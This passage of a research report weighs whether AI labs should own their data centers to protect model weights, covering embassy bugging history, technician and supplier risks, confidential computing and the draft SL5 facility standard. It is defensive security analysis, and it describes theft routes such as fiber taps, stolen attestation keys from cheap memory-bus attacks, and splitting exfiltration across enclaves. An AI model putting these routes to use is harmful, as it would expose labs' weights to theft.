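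| Remote hands | Servers that a colocation customer asks them to work on | The facility company | None, because the lab's technicians do this work |
| Vendor engineers | Equipment their company made | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Guards | Doors, cameras and badge systems | The provider, the landlord or a security firm | The lab or a security firm |
| Cleaners | Floors and the space around the racks | The provider or a cleaning firm | The lab or a cleaning firm |

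### The US embassy in Moscow

In 1979, the United States began building a new embassy in Moscow with Soviet workers and materials. US intelligence agencies expected listening devices and thought they could neutralize any they found. But Soviet factories cast the concrete parts off-site without American supervision, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987).

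The builders put the devices into the structure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes a power source buried in a wall and steel reinforcing bars that doubled as transmitters. Workers also threw loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete, which made the real devices much harder to find with electronic scanners and metal detectors.

The Soviet Union was building its own embassy in Washington at the same time and took much more care. About 30 Soviet supervisors watched an average of 100 American workers, while in Moscow 20 to 30 US Navy construction sailors watched 600 to 800 Soviet laborers. The Soviets poured all their concrete on site and stopped work when they doubted a material. Their plans labeled rooms only as office space, while the American plans named nearly every office, so the Soviet builders in Moscow could tell which rooms mattered most.

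The committee found that the United States had clear warnings as early as 1979. The United States didn't stop construction until August 1985, when the embassy building was 65% complete. Officials told Gertz (1987, *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'*) that by then, removing some of the listening devices would have permanently damaged the building's support structure. The committee recommended demolishing the building because nobody could be sure of finding every device.

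In December 1991, the head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, gave the US ambassador the plans for bugging the embassy, but the ambassador replied that people would suspect the KGB of keeping a quarter of the devices secret. The United States eventually tore down the top floors and rebuilt them for sensitive work, using contractors with top secret clearances and materials that armed guards escorted from Finland. It kept the lower floors for public business. The embassy opened in May 2000, almost 15 years after work had stopped, at a cost of more than $370 million.

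### How far the embassy resembles a server hall

Supervision would be just as hard at a modern data center. Meta would need about 1,200 supervisors for its 4,000 workers in El Paso to match the ratio of supervisors to workers that the Soviets used in Washington. It would have only 100 to 200 at the ratio the Americans used in Moscow. Data center builders also use many factory-made parts, including whole power and cooling modules, which supervisors at the site see only after someone else has assembled and closed them.

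Both kinds of project also face pressure to finish. The Senate committee found that the United States was unwilling to put security ahead of the pace of construction, and a lab that has already paid for its accelerators would find it hard to delay a building over one suspicious module. Yet IAPS notes that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way.

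But a microphone in a wall suited the embassy because people there spoke secrets aloud. Model weights sit in chips and travel through cables, so to steal them, a device hidden in concrete would have to tap a cable or sit very close to an accelerator, then send terabytes out of the building unnoticed. The control room and offices are more like the embassy, since engineers discuss their work and type passwords there.

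The risk also depends on who employs the builders. In Moscow, a hostile government controlled the laborers and the factories. A foreign intelligence service targeting a site in Texas would have to recruit workers at ordinary construction firms or get its own people hired. The risk is greater for labs that build abroad. IAPS expects many AI data centers to be built outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable.

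The lab installs servers after most of the builders have left and, unlike concrete, replaces them every few years. Power lines and cable trays last much longer, so a device hidden in them could outlast several generations of servers, though it would still need a way to get useful data from each new one.

A lab that commissions a building, rather than buying a finished one, can choose the contractor, inspect the factories and photograph the walls before workers close them. A lab that plans to lease could negotiate the same rights, so getting involved early matters more here than owning the building.

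### What a technician can do with a server, a cable or a drive

A technician who opens a server can remove a drive, add a card or swap a board for one with altered firmware. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how Google repairs its servers, reports that each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. One altered part could therefore be hard to spot. Without opening the case, a technician can plug a small device into a USB port or connect a laptop to the management network.

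Technicians normally shut a server down before replacing its internal parts, which clears the weights from the accelerators' memory. A thief would therefore do better to plant something that copies the weights once the server is running again. Sabotage is easier than theft because anyone with physical access to the server can unplug a cable.

In 1984, US investigators found that Soviet agents had hidden electronic transmitters in typewriters at the old US embassy in Moscow, which gave the Soviets access to some of its communications. The typewriters looked normal and kept working. The State Department responded by controlling how it bought, stored, shipped, installed and repaired such machines. A lab has to protect its servers at the same stages.

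A technician can join two networks that should be separate by plugging a cable into the wrong port. A thief could copy the traffic in a fiber by using an optical splitter, which diverts part of the light. Operators often leave traffic inside a cluster unencrypted to save time. A tap on one accelerator's link would capture only a small part of a large model, while a tap on a link to the storage system might capture far more.

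Technicians have good reasons to handle these cables. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average.

A failed drive is easy to steal because someone has to remove it anyway, and it may still be readable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a firmware bug that left some of Meta's drives in read-only mode, which prevents anyone from erasing them by overwriting. Unless the lab has encrypted such a drive and kept the key elsewhere, it needs to shred the drive on site. Manufacturers often want failed parts back under warranty, so the lab should also buy the right to keep its drives.

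### How often people need to touch the machines

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model. Training on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about 7.8 times a day, and hardware problems caused 78% of the interruptions. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day.

Meta's newer figures suggest different failure rates. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean about 29 interruptions a day on 100,000 GPUs. But they also give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, for a cluster of that size. Larger jobs may fail more often per GPU because they also rely on network links between buildings.

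The failure rate of a much smaller cluster falls between these two rates. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), from a company that makes software for managing AI clusters, records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 newer B200 GPUs. That would be about 61 failures a day on 100,000 GPUs, though 17 failures are too few for a precise estimate.

Many failures don't need a technician's visit because they go away when the training software restarts on the same hardware. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a share of 22.7% across 19 large jobs at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The table corrects each failure rate using both figures.

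| Failure rate from | Failures a day at 100,000 GPUs | If a restart fixes 22.7% | If a restart fixes 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 training | 47 | 37 | 13 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, job on 32,000 GPUs | 29 | 22 | 8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, cluster of 100,000 GPUs | 80 | 62 | 22 |
| Lablup | 61 | 47 | 17 |

The newer rates therefore leave between 8 and 62 failures a day that a simple restart can't fix. Some of these don't require anyone to go to the machine. Of Lablup's 17 failures, 10 came with a standard NVIDIA error code. The recommended response to all 10 was to restart the software, reset the GPU or reboot the server, which an engineer can usually do remotely. A technician has to go in if the fault keeps coming back.

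In Meta's list of causes, about 60% of the interruptions on 32,000 GPUs involved a part that a technician could replace, such as accelerator memory, a drive or a network cable. Applying that share to Meta's two newer rates gives another estimate, 17 to 48 visits a day. IBM's hardware failure rates, which *ReviveMoE* (2026) puts at 2% to 5% a month, suggest fewer visits. If those percentages refer to servers, a cluster with 12,500 servers would have 8 to 21 failures a day.

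Twenty visits a day is a reasonable estimate for 100,000 GPUs, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. That is 7,300 visits a year, or more than one for every two servers.

The true number may be higher because one fault can take several visits. Google's software chooses the next repair, a technician carries it out, and the server goes through hours of tests. For a suspected processor fault, the technician first removes and reinserts the processor, then replaces it if the fault persists, and finally replaces the whole motherboard. These estimates also leave out upgrades, new installations and faults that don't interrupt a training job.

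Some visitors come from other companies. IBM found that many of its failures required repair by the vendor. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI developer's fleet of several thousand GPUs, also lists handing a machine to its vendor as a possible repair. Suppliers may help with diagnosis too. Five organizations, including NVIDIA's Korean office and the storage system's maker, shared monitoring data from Lablup's cluster.

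### Controls on people in the server hall

A lab could require two people at every repair. With 20 one-hour repairs a day, the second person would add 140 hours of work a week, or about four full-time jobs. With 62 repairs a day, the rule would add about 11 jobs, which a site with 300 staff could afford. The rule gives little protection if the second person isn't watching or is helping the first one steal, so the lab should change the pairs often and choose them at random.

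Escorts are more useful for vendor engineers and cleaners, who have no reason to be in the hall alone. An escort has to understand the work well enough to notice when an engineer does something unnecessary. Microsoft's remote "digital escorts" often lacked that knowledge, and being there in person wouldn't have fixed that.

Google's way of assigning repairs could also help with security, because when software chooses the repair, a lab can check whether the technician did only that job. A technician with an order to replace a fan has no reason to remove a drive. But the check depends on accurate records, and Wen and colleagues mention that the repair data sometimes list the wrong action. A dishonest technician could also loosen a cable to create a fault and get an order to open the server they want to access.

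A lab can't rely on ordinary post-repair tests to detect tampering. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 2 to 2.5 hours of tests that stress each repaired machine's processors and connections. These show whether the machine works, but to look for tampering, the lab would also have to check the firmware and compare each part's serial number with its purchase records.

Tamper-evident seals can show that someone has opened a server, but 20 legitimate repairs a day also break 20 seals. Someone other than the technician has to match each broken seal to a repair order. Guards stop taking alarms seriously if too many turn out to be false. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that frequent apparent false alarms at the old Moscow embassy made staff slow to respond.

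Drives need similar records. The lab should note a drive's serial number when a technician removes it and have two people watch the shredder destroy it. If a drive goes missing between the rack and the shredder, the lab will know which one it was and who last had it.

The most effective control may be to open the hall less often. A lab with spare servers can leave broken ones in the rack and repair a week's failures in one supervised session. With 20 failures a day, an average of 70 of the 12,500 servers (about 0.6%) would be waiting for repair, but nobody would need to enter the hall in a hurry at night.

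Retiring the worst machines would also reduce visits. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators kept a server out of a training job. Some of these exclusions were precautions rather than responses to confirmed hardware faults.

### Choosing, vetting and watching the staff

Ownership can give a lab the right to choose, vet and watch the people inside its data center, but it still needs them. At a rented site, the lab can ask the provider for background checks, but the provider decides whom to hire and usually keeps the camera footage and door logs. A lab that runs its own site can set the checks, compare the logs with its repair orders and remove someone the same day. If the lab hires a contractor to run the building, it has these powers only if the contract grants them. The strictest published designs add their own rules for vetting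 and construction.

The Senate committee recommended replacing foreign workers at embassies in high-risk countries with Americans. More than 200 Soviet citizens had worked in support jobs at the Moscow embassy. The committee also urged the State Department to develop its own staff to run and maintain the buildings instead of contracting the work out.

But the same report describes how one of the embassy's own guards, US Marine Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, admitted in December 1986 to helping the KGB get access to classified material. The alarms for the secure area depended on a single Marine at the main guard post. Thieves have worked for AI and cloud companies too, so a lab has to watch its own guards and technicians as well as its contractors.

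The lab also has to find these people. Half of US data center technician vacancies stay open for more than a month (Hale, 2026, *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*). Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are working with colleges to train more workers (Valley, 2026, *Tech companies enlist colleges to help them train data center workers*). A lab that rejects many applicants or spends months vetting them will have trouble competing for technicians.

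Data centers also have to keep hiring new employees. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, surveyed 470 owners and operators for its *Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025), and 57% named junior and mid-level operations staff among the jobs with the highest turnover. Turnover was worse at colocation companies than at businesses that run their own data centers, so a lab might keep its technicians longer than a colocation company would, though the survey compared ordinary businesses, not AI labs.

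Because of turnover, many more people gain access to a site over time than work there at once. Suppose a site has 300 workers and replaces 30% of them each year. After five years, about 750 people would have worked there. The lab would have to vet 90 new workers a year and cancel the badges and passwords of the 90 who left. If it couldn't fill the jobs itself, it might hire technicians through an agency, which would then do much of the choosing.

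## Chip suppliers and encrypted computing

A lab can hire and vet everyone in its own data center, but other companies designed and made the equipment. These suppliers stay in the trusted computing base whether the lab rents or owns its machines. Some of them also sell hardware for confidential computing, an alternative to ownership in which the lab rents servers whose hardware hides the weights from the provider's administrators.

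### The companies behind one server

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested an AI server that Supermicro built with two Intel processors, eight NVIDIA accelerators and an SK Hynix drive. NVIDIA designs its accelerators, but a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them.

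| Supplier | What it could do, deliberately or after a break-in |
|---|---|
| Chip designer | Leave a hidden way to read memory, or lose the keys that prove a chip is genuine |
| Foundry | Add or change circuits during manufacture |
| Memory maker | Hide extra circuits in the memory, or supply parts that fail early |
| Server assembler | Add a device, swap a part or load altered firmware |
| Driver author | Release an update that copies or alters the weights |

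These attacks vary widely in difficulty. A foundry would have to add a working circuit to a finished layout of billions of transistors without the designer noticing. An attack through a driver update would be easier, because the update reaches customers as an ordinary download and the driver already handles the weights on their way to the accelerator.

Owning an accelerator doesn't let a lab inspect its design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's protected mode, reports that only the driver's kernel module was open source, so the study relies on guesses about how some other parts work. Cloud companies that buy the same accelerators can't inspect the design either, nor can the labs that rent from them.

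### What a direct buyer can change

A lab that buys its own servers has more influence over what happens to them between the factory and the rack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, describes two ways to attack a supplier's products. An attacker can change the source code at the supplier, which a customer can do little to prevent. An attacker can also replace or tamper with hardware before installation.

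At a rented site, the provider chooses the freight company, signs for the hardware and decides how closely to check it. A lab that takes delivery itself can require sealed containers, send someone to the assembler's factory, and compare serial numbers and firmware with the manufacturer's records. It can also choose which company assembles the racks, or do some of that work itself.

The lab may not inspect servers better than the provider did. A hyperscaler receives servers every week and probably has an experienced inspection team, while a lab would have to build one. Buying directly can also help an attacker choose a target, because servers addressed to an AI lab will almost certainly run that lab's models, while those addressed to a large cloud company could end up serving any customer.

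Legal ownership matters little for detecting tampering. Whoever opens the crates is in the best position to notice a broken seal, whether or not they own the hardware. A finance company, for example, owns some of the TPUs that Anthropic leases. A lab that leases its servers could negotiate the right to open the crates itself.

### Custom chips have suppliers too

A lab that designs its own accelerator no longer has to trust NVIDIA's designers with that chip. It still needs chip-design software, a foundry, memory and an assembler. It will probably also hire a design partner and license some ready-made circuits, so the number of suppliers could go up. Few foundries can make the most advanced chips, so the lab's chip may well come from the same factory as NVIDIA's.

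A lab with its own chip gains some control, because its engineers can read most of the design, write the firmware and hold the keys that identify genuine chips. But outside researchers look for flaws in NVIDIA's products because so many people use them, and they would have less reason and less opportunity to study a chip that only one lab owns.

Renting another company's custom chips only changes the supplier. When Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs instead of NVIDIA's accelerators, it trusts Google's chip designers instead of NVIDIA's. If the TPUs are in Google's cloud, Google both designs and operates the chips while also competing with Anthropic.

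### How a rented machine gets the key

The processor encrypts the memory of the machine's protected area, or trusted execution environment, with keys that the host software never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators also encrypt data in hardware as it moves between the processor and the accelerators and from one accelerator to another.

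Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the protected area can get the key to the weights:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and stores them with the provider, and the host copies the encrypted file into the protected area.
2. The protected area opens an encrypted connection to the lab's key service and sends an attestation, which includes a temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the measured software with the versions the lab has approved.
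4. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key so that only this protected area can open it, and sends it back.
5. The protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The provider's host passes these messages along but can't read the key. If the protection works, the lab has to trust the provider's host, storage and network administrators only to keep the service available. NVIDIA notes that the operator can still switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to start it.

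In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing service for whole physical servers. It lets developers of frontier models use dedicated servers at clouds and neoclouds, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the lab as operating and verifying the environment itself, with the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. A lab could therefore get much of the software control it would have on its own servers while another company owns the servers and the building.

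### Whom the lab trusts instead

The lab already trusts the processor and accelerator makers to build working chips. With confidential computing, it also relies on them to prevent the provider from accessing its workloads and to protect the keys that attestation depends on. If someone steals those keys, the key service can't distinguish a protected machine from an unprotected one.

How much the lab has to trust others with its keys depends on where it runs the key service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places. The easiest is the lab's account with the same cloud provider, but that leaves the keys within the provider's reach. Someone who steals the lab's administrator login could also edit the release rules and decrypt the weights. If the lab runs the key service on its own machine elsewhere, the provider can't change those rules, but the lab has to secure the connection and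 write code that checks attestations correctly, which is hard. The lab can also run the key service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves that area. This is harder to build, but RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 effectively require it.

A lab could therefore rent tens of thousands of accelerators and still benefit from owning one small, well-guarded room for the service that manages its encryption keys. The people who run that room would be among the lab's most powerful insiders.

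The approved software needs checking too, since it handles the decrypted weights. A programmer, or someone who breaks into the computer that builds the software, could add hidden code that sends the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend having different parties build the program separately and compare the results. They also warn that if the lab finds a flaw in an approved program but forgets to withdraw its approval, an attacker can run the flawed version, get the key and then exploit the flaw.

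### Gaps in the protection

*CloakLM* (2026) explains that even in encrypted computing, the weights sit unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory, and the hardware controls which software can access them. Encrypting that memory would slow down every calculation that uses it.

On NVIDIA's B300 servers, software on the provider's host sets up the switches that connect the accelerators. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check the accelerators but not this software or the routes it has programmed. A customer whose model needs several accelerators therefore still has to trust the provider to connect them correctly.

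*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested NVIDIA's encrypted computing system and found that it secures bulk data but not always the information around it. The paper calls the system a major step forward, though hard for outsiders to analyze. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Yin and Wang also measured the slowdown. The accelerators calculated at 99.8% of their normal rate, but output fell by 13% to 27% in most of the model-serving tests because moving data between the processor and the accelerators became much slower. To compensate, a lab would need about 15% to 37% more accelerators. Better software reduces the loss, and changing one setting recovered 57% of it in one test. A lightly loaded service lost only 1.1%. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which sells confidential computing, and they ran most of their B300 tests only once. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance.

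There is less evidence for training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only serving, and Yin and Wang didn't test the network between servers, which a large training run uses constantly. If a lab trains a model without protection and encrypts it only before release, anyone who can read the training machines can copy the weights before they are encrypted.

### Three cheap physical attacks

Confidential computing has a bigger gap for a lab deciding whether to rent. Its vendors have always excluded attackers with physical access from the threats they promise to stop, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). This exclusion mattered less when such attacks seemed to need an expensive laboratory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment.

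In 2025, researchers published three much cheaper attacks on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, and several of them then developed TEE.fail, which extended the attack to newer servers. SGX and TDX are Intel's protections, SEV-SNP is AMD's, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

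| Attack | Equipment cost | Affected products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to data that the hardware should protect |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Theft of the keys that sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Theft of attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine, and of a signing key from a protected AMD virtual machine |

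None of the three teams read weights out of an accelerator's memory, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key may not need to. The WireTap team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), says such an attacker could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code where it can be observed. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the work on an unprotected machine. A key service that accepted such an attestation would give the attacker the decryption key.

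The attacker might not need access to the lab's servers, because one genuine machine anywhere could supply the stolen key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that an attestation doesn't show where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check a machine's location or plan to accept only processors on an approved list. A lab could do the same, but someone it trusts would have to confirm which processors are in its data center and update the list when technicians replace them.

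Intel and AMD accepted the findings but didn't promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, but Intel maintains that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD ruled out a fix for the same reason in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to the Battering RAM team. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

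A company may still respond to an attack it considers "out of scope," but a lab can't count on that. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a different flaw that also required physical access, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

### Who could carry out such an attack

These attacks are cheap, but they require the right access. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail requires about three minutes of work on the hardware and control of the operating system's kernel. A technician usually has only physical access, and a remote administrator, such as one of Microsoft's engineers in China, has only software access, so either would need an accomplice or a second break-in.

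A provider employs both technicians and administrators, so if its executives wanted the weights, as in Habryka's scenario, they could send one of each to the same server. Confidential computing therefore protects a lab much better from one dishonest employee than from a dishonest company, or from a government that can give the company orders.

KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for the Battering RAM attack, and warns that it can be carried out without leaving a trace. A dishonest technician at a site with 20 repairs a day would have many chances to open a server. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, although confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

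### What the newest accelerators change

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends confidential computing from single servers to a whole rack. It encrypts the connections among 72 accelerators and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat. Tom's Hardware reports that the new processor, Vera, has confidential computing features from the chip designer Arm that its predecessor, Grace, lacked. Because NVIDIA designs both the accelerators and the processors, a lab that uses these racks doesn't need to trust Intel or AMD to protect its model weights, but it depends even more on NVIDIA.

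A bigger protected area is also harder to verify. CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, scheduled an NVIDIA talk in June on the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as one system. A large training run also needs many racks, so data still has to travel between them.

It isn't clear whether the new racks resist physical attacks any better. The three 2025 teams didn't test Vera, which uses a different type of memory, but its memory also comes on removable modules. NVIDIA's encryption of the connections doesn't settle the question, because Intel and AMD encrypted their memory too.

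Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nscale and SpaceXAI among the cloud companies adopting the technology. The list doesn't show that any of them uses it for a particular lab's models.

A lab that uses other companies' accelerators needs a different solution. If an accelerator has no protection of its own, the lab can attach it to a protected area on the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, because data then travels unencrypted between the two.

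### Substitutes or complements

The case for renting with confidential computing is strongest if the lab mainly worries about the provider's administrators. Owning a data center removes them from one campus, and only once the lab has built it and hired replacements. Confidential computing could keep them from reading the weights at many rented sites, including the clouds where customers already buy the model. It can also keep the lab's own administrators from reading the weights, whereas ownership gives more of the lab's administrators access.

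Control of the building matters more if the lab expects someone to tamper with the hardware. RAND recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that confidential computing requires the protected area to resist physical attacks. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA don't promise this resistance, so guards, locks and supervised repairs have to provide the missing protection.

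| Arrangement | Administrators who can read the weights | People who can physically attack the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Rented, without confidential computing | The provider's and some of the lab's | The provider's staff |
| Rented, with confidential computing | None, if the protection works | The provider's staff |
| Run by the lab, without confidential computing | The lab's | The lab's staff and visitors |
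| Run by the lab, with confidential computing | None, if the protection works | The lab's staff and visitors |

A lab can therefore use either confidential computing or ownership to keep out a provider's administrators, but combining them helps protect the weights from everyone. The physical protection comes from controlling the building, which a lab can do without legally owning it. In every case, the lab still has to trust the chip and server suppliers.

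Better hardware could eventually make the data center itself matter less. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible ways to improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Some of the researchers work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI labs, though independent reviewers checked the work for bias. The weight-storage module still has to be designed and built.

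Until then, a lab that runs its own data center has good reason to use confidential computing there too, because without it a single administrator may be able to copy the weights. To get past that protection with an attack like TEE.fail, a thief would need both control of the host software and access to the hardware. The lab can give those two kinds of access to different people and check that nobody has both, whereas at a rented site the provider decides who gets each.

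## What the strictest published facility designs require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public rules for a data center that has to keep out the most capable states. It sets conditions for the network, the rooms and the people who enter them, but not for who owns the building, so it doesn't require a lab to own its data center.

Thiergart's SL5 Task Force published the standard in March 2026 as a draft, version 0.1. It is voluntary and extends NIST's catalog of security controls. NIST (2026) put a talk about it on the agenda of a workshop on AI data center security. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, because the Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation, with up to $1 billion and the help of a state.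 According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs.

### A network with no outside connections

The draft requires an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can include several data centers and the lab's offices, joined by encrypted links. Customers can't reach a model on this network, so the draft covers only development, training and use inside the lab. If the lab also sold the same model through an ordinary cloud, a thief could try to steal that copy instead.

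Cloud companies usually manage their sites remotely, which an air gap prevents. Their engineers would have to work from a secured room on the isolated network. A hyperscaler could probably arrange this, since Amazon already runs separate clouds for secret and top secret government work. A neocloud might have to build the tools and hire the staff first. In either case, the lab should search for forgotten connections, such as a modem that lets a chiller's manufacturer diagnose faults.

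Within this network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single facility. Enclaves run only tested, signed software, and engineers can't write and run code inside them interactively. The lab can have enclaves at several sites but can't connect them directly, so it has to move large files between them on encrypted drives. Like a fiber carrier, the driver who transports the drives can lose the weights but can't read them.

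Whoever holds the signing keys decides which code can access the weights, so the lab should keep those keys even if another company runs the machines.

The draft allows an enclave to share a building with areas that have no path to protected information. A landlord could therefore rent the next hall to someone else. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warns that a Chinese company could rent the server next door. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Requiring a separate building would rule out most ordinary colocation, but not a lease on a whole building.

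### How long a theft would take

A model's weights are much larger than most of the text it produces. The draft therefore calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights takes too long even if nobody notices the theft. The draft lets each lab set the limit.

Suppose the model is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the limit is 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second:

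8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds

8,000,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 93 days

The table also shows how much text each limit would let through, at about four bytes per token and without compression.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 terabyte | Tokens of text per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 926 days | About 3,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About 31,000 |
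| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | About 310,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | About 3.1 million |

A limit of 1 megabit per second would let about 600 people or AI agents each receive 50 tokens a second. A large public service needs far more bandwidth. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate that an attacker could steal a 1-terabyte model in about a day if the service sends out 1,000 gigabytes daily. The limit is therefore much more useful for a model that only the lab's own staff use.

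A thief who used the whole allowance would block legitimate answers, which someone would probably notice. Theft at a tenth of that rate would take about two and a half years instead of 93 days. But a thief who got into ten enclaves with the same model could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in 9.3 days at the full rate. Storing each weight with half as many bits would halve the time but make the model somewhat worse.

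Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound traffic in May 2025. The system it described blocks suspicious traffic after detecting unusual bandwidth use, and Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time. The draft's limit is stricter because it doesn't depend on detection.

At a rented site, the limiter has to sit between the enclave and the rest of the provider's network. Otherwise, the provider's staff could copy the weights to another server on that network at full speed. The lab should also control the limiter and the cables around it, because a provider that can raise the limit or plug in a second cable is still in the TCB for secrecy.

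### Rooms for classified information

Any machine with network access to protected information must be in a "Red Zone". The draft bases these zones on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. Windows are banned unless safety codes require them, and every entrance has two interlocking doors so nobody can follow someone else in.

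Red Zones also need protection against leaks through radio waves and power lines. Builders must shield the room and condition its power supply, and all equipment must use cables instead of wireless connections. Racks that process the protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. In open air, moving an antenna from 1 meter to roughly 100 kilometers away from a chip would weaken the signal by the same amount.

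A landlord can build all of this to the lab's specifications. It is harder to settle who should confirm that the work meets the rules. Government agencies accredit rooms for classified information, but under the draft, the organization's own chief security officer or site security manager would do so. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Certification would provide even less assurance if the lab left it to the provider, because the provider would want to start collecting rent.

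### Who may enter, and with whom

Only people with the top vetting grade, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, must have a SenL-5 escort at all times, and everything they do must be logged.

Under this rule, an electrician without the top grade needs an escort, whether the landlord or the lab employs them. The rule also makes people with the top grade valuable, because keeping two of them in one zone around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs, before holidays and sick leave.

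A landlord whose staff rarely need to enter could accept the rule fairly easily. A company that operates the servers would find it much harder, because its technicians go in every day. Those technicians could hold the top grade themselves if the contract let the lab set the vetting requirements and reject candidates. But two technicians from the same provider could still act together on an executive's orders, and the draft doesn't say who must employ each member of a pair. A lab worried about its provider should require one of the two to be a lab employee.

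Red Zones include offices with access to the protected network, so the rule, taken literally, would require many of the lab's own researchers to be escorted at their desks. *Personnel Screening*, a later working text of the vetting rule from the SL5 Task Force, refers instead to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which would affect far fewer people.

### What a contract could cover

The draft already relies on contracts for much of its security. It requires agreements with accelerator makers to specify security features, and it requires main contractors to pass security requirements down to subcontractors. A lab could write the facility rules into a lease or cloud contract in the same way. The table gives a judgment of what each kind of company could agree to, though any of them might refuse.

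| Requirement | Landlord | Neocloud | Hyperscaler | What the lab should control itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Yes, if building controls stay off it | Yes, if it gives up remote management | Yes, with experience from government clouds | The list of permitted connections and searches for others |
| Weights confined to one facility | Yes, with enough separate space | Yes | Yes, if its storage makes no copies elsewhere | Signing keys and the keys to encrypted drives |
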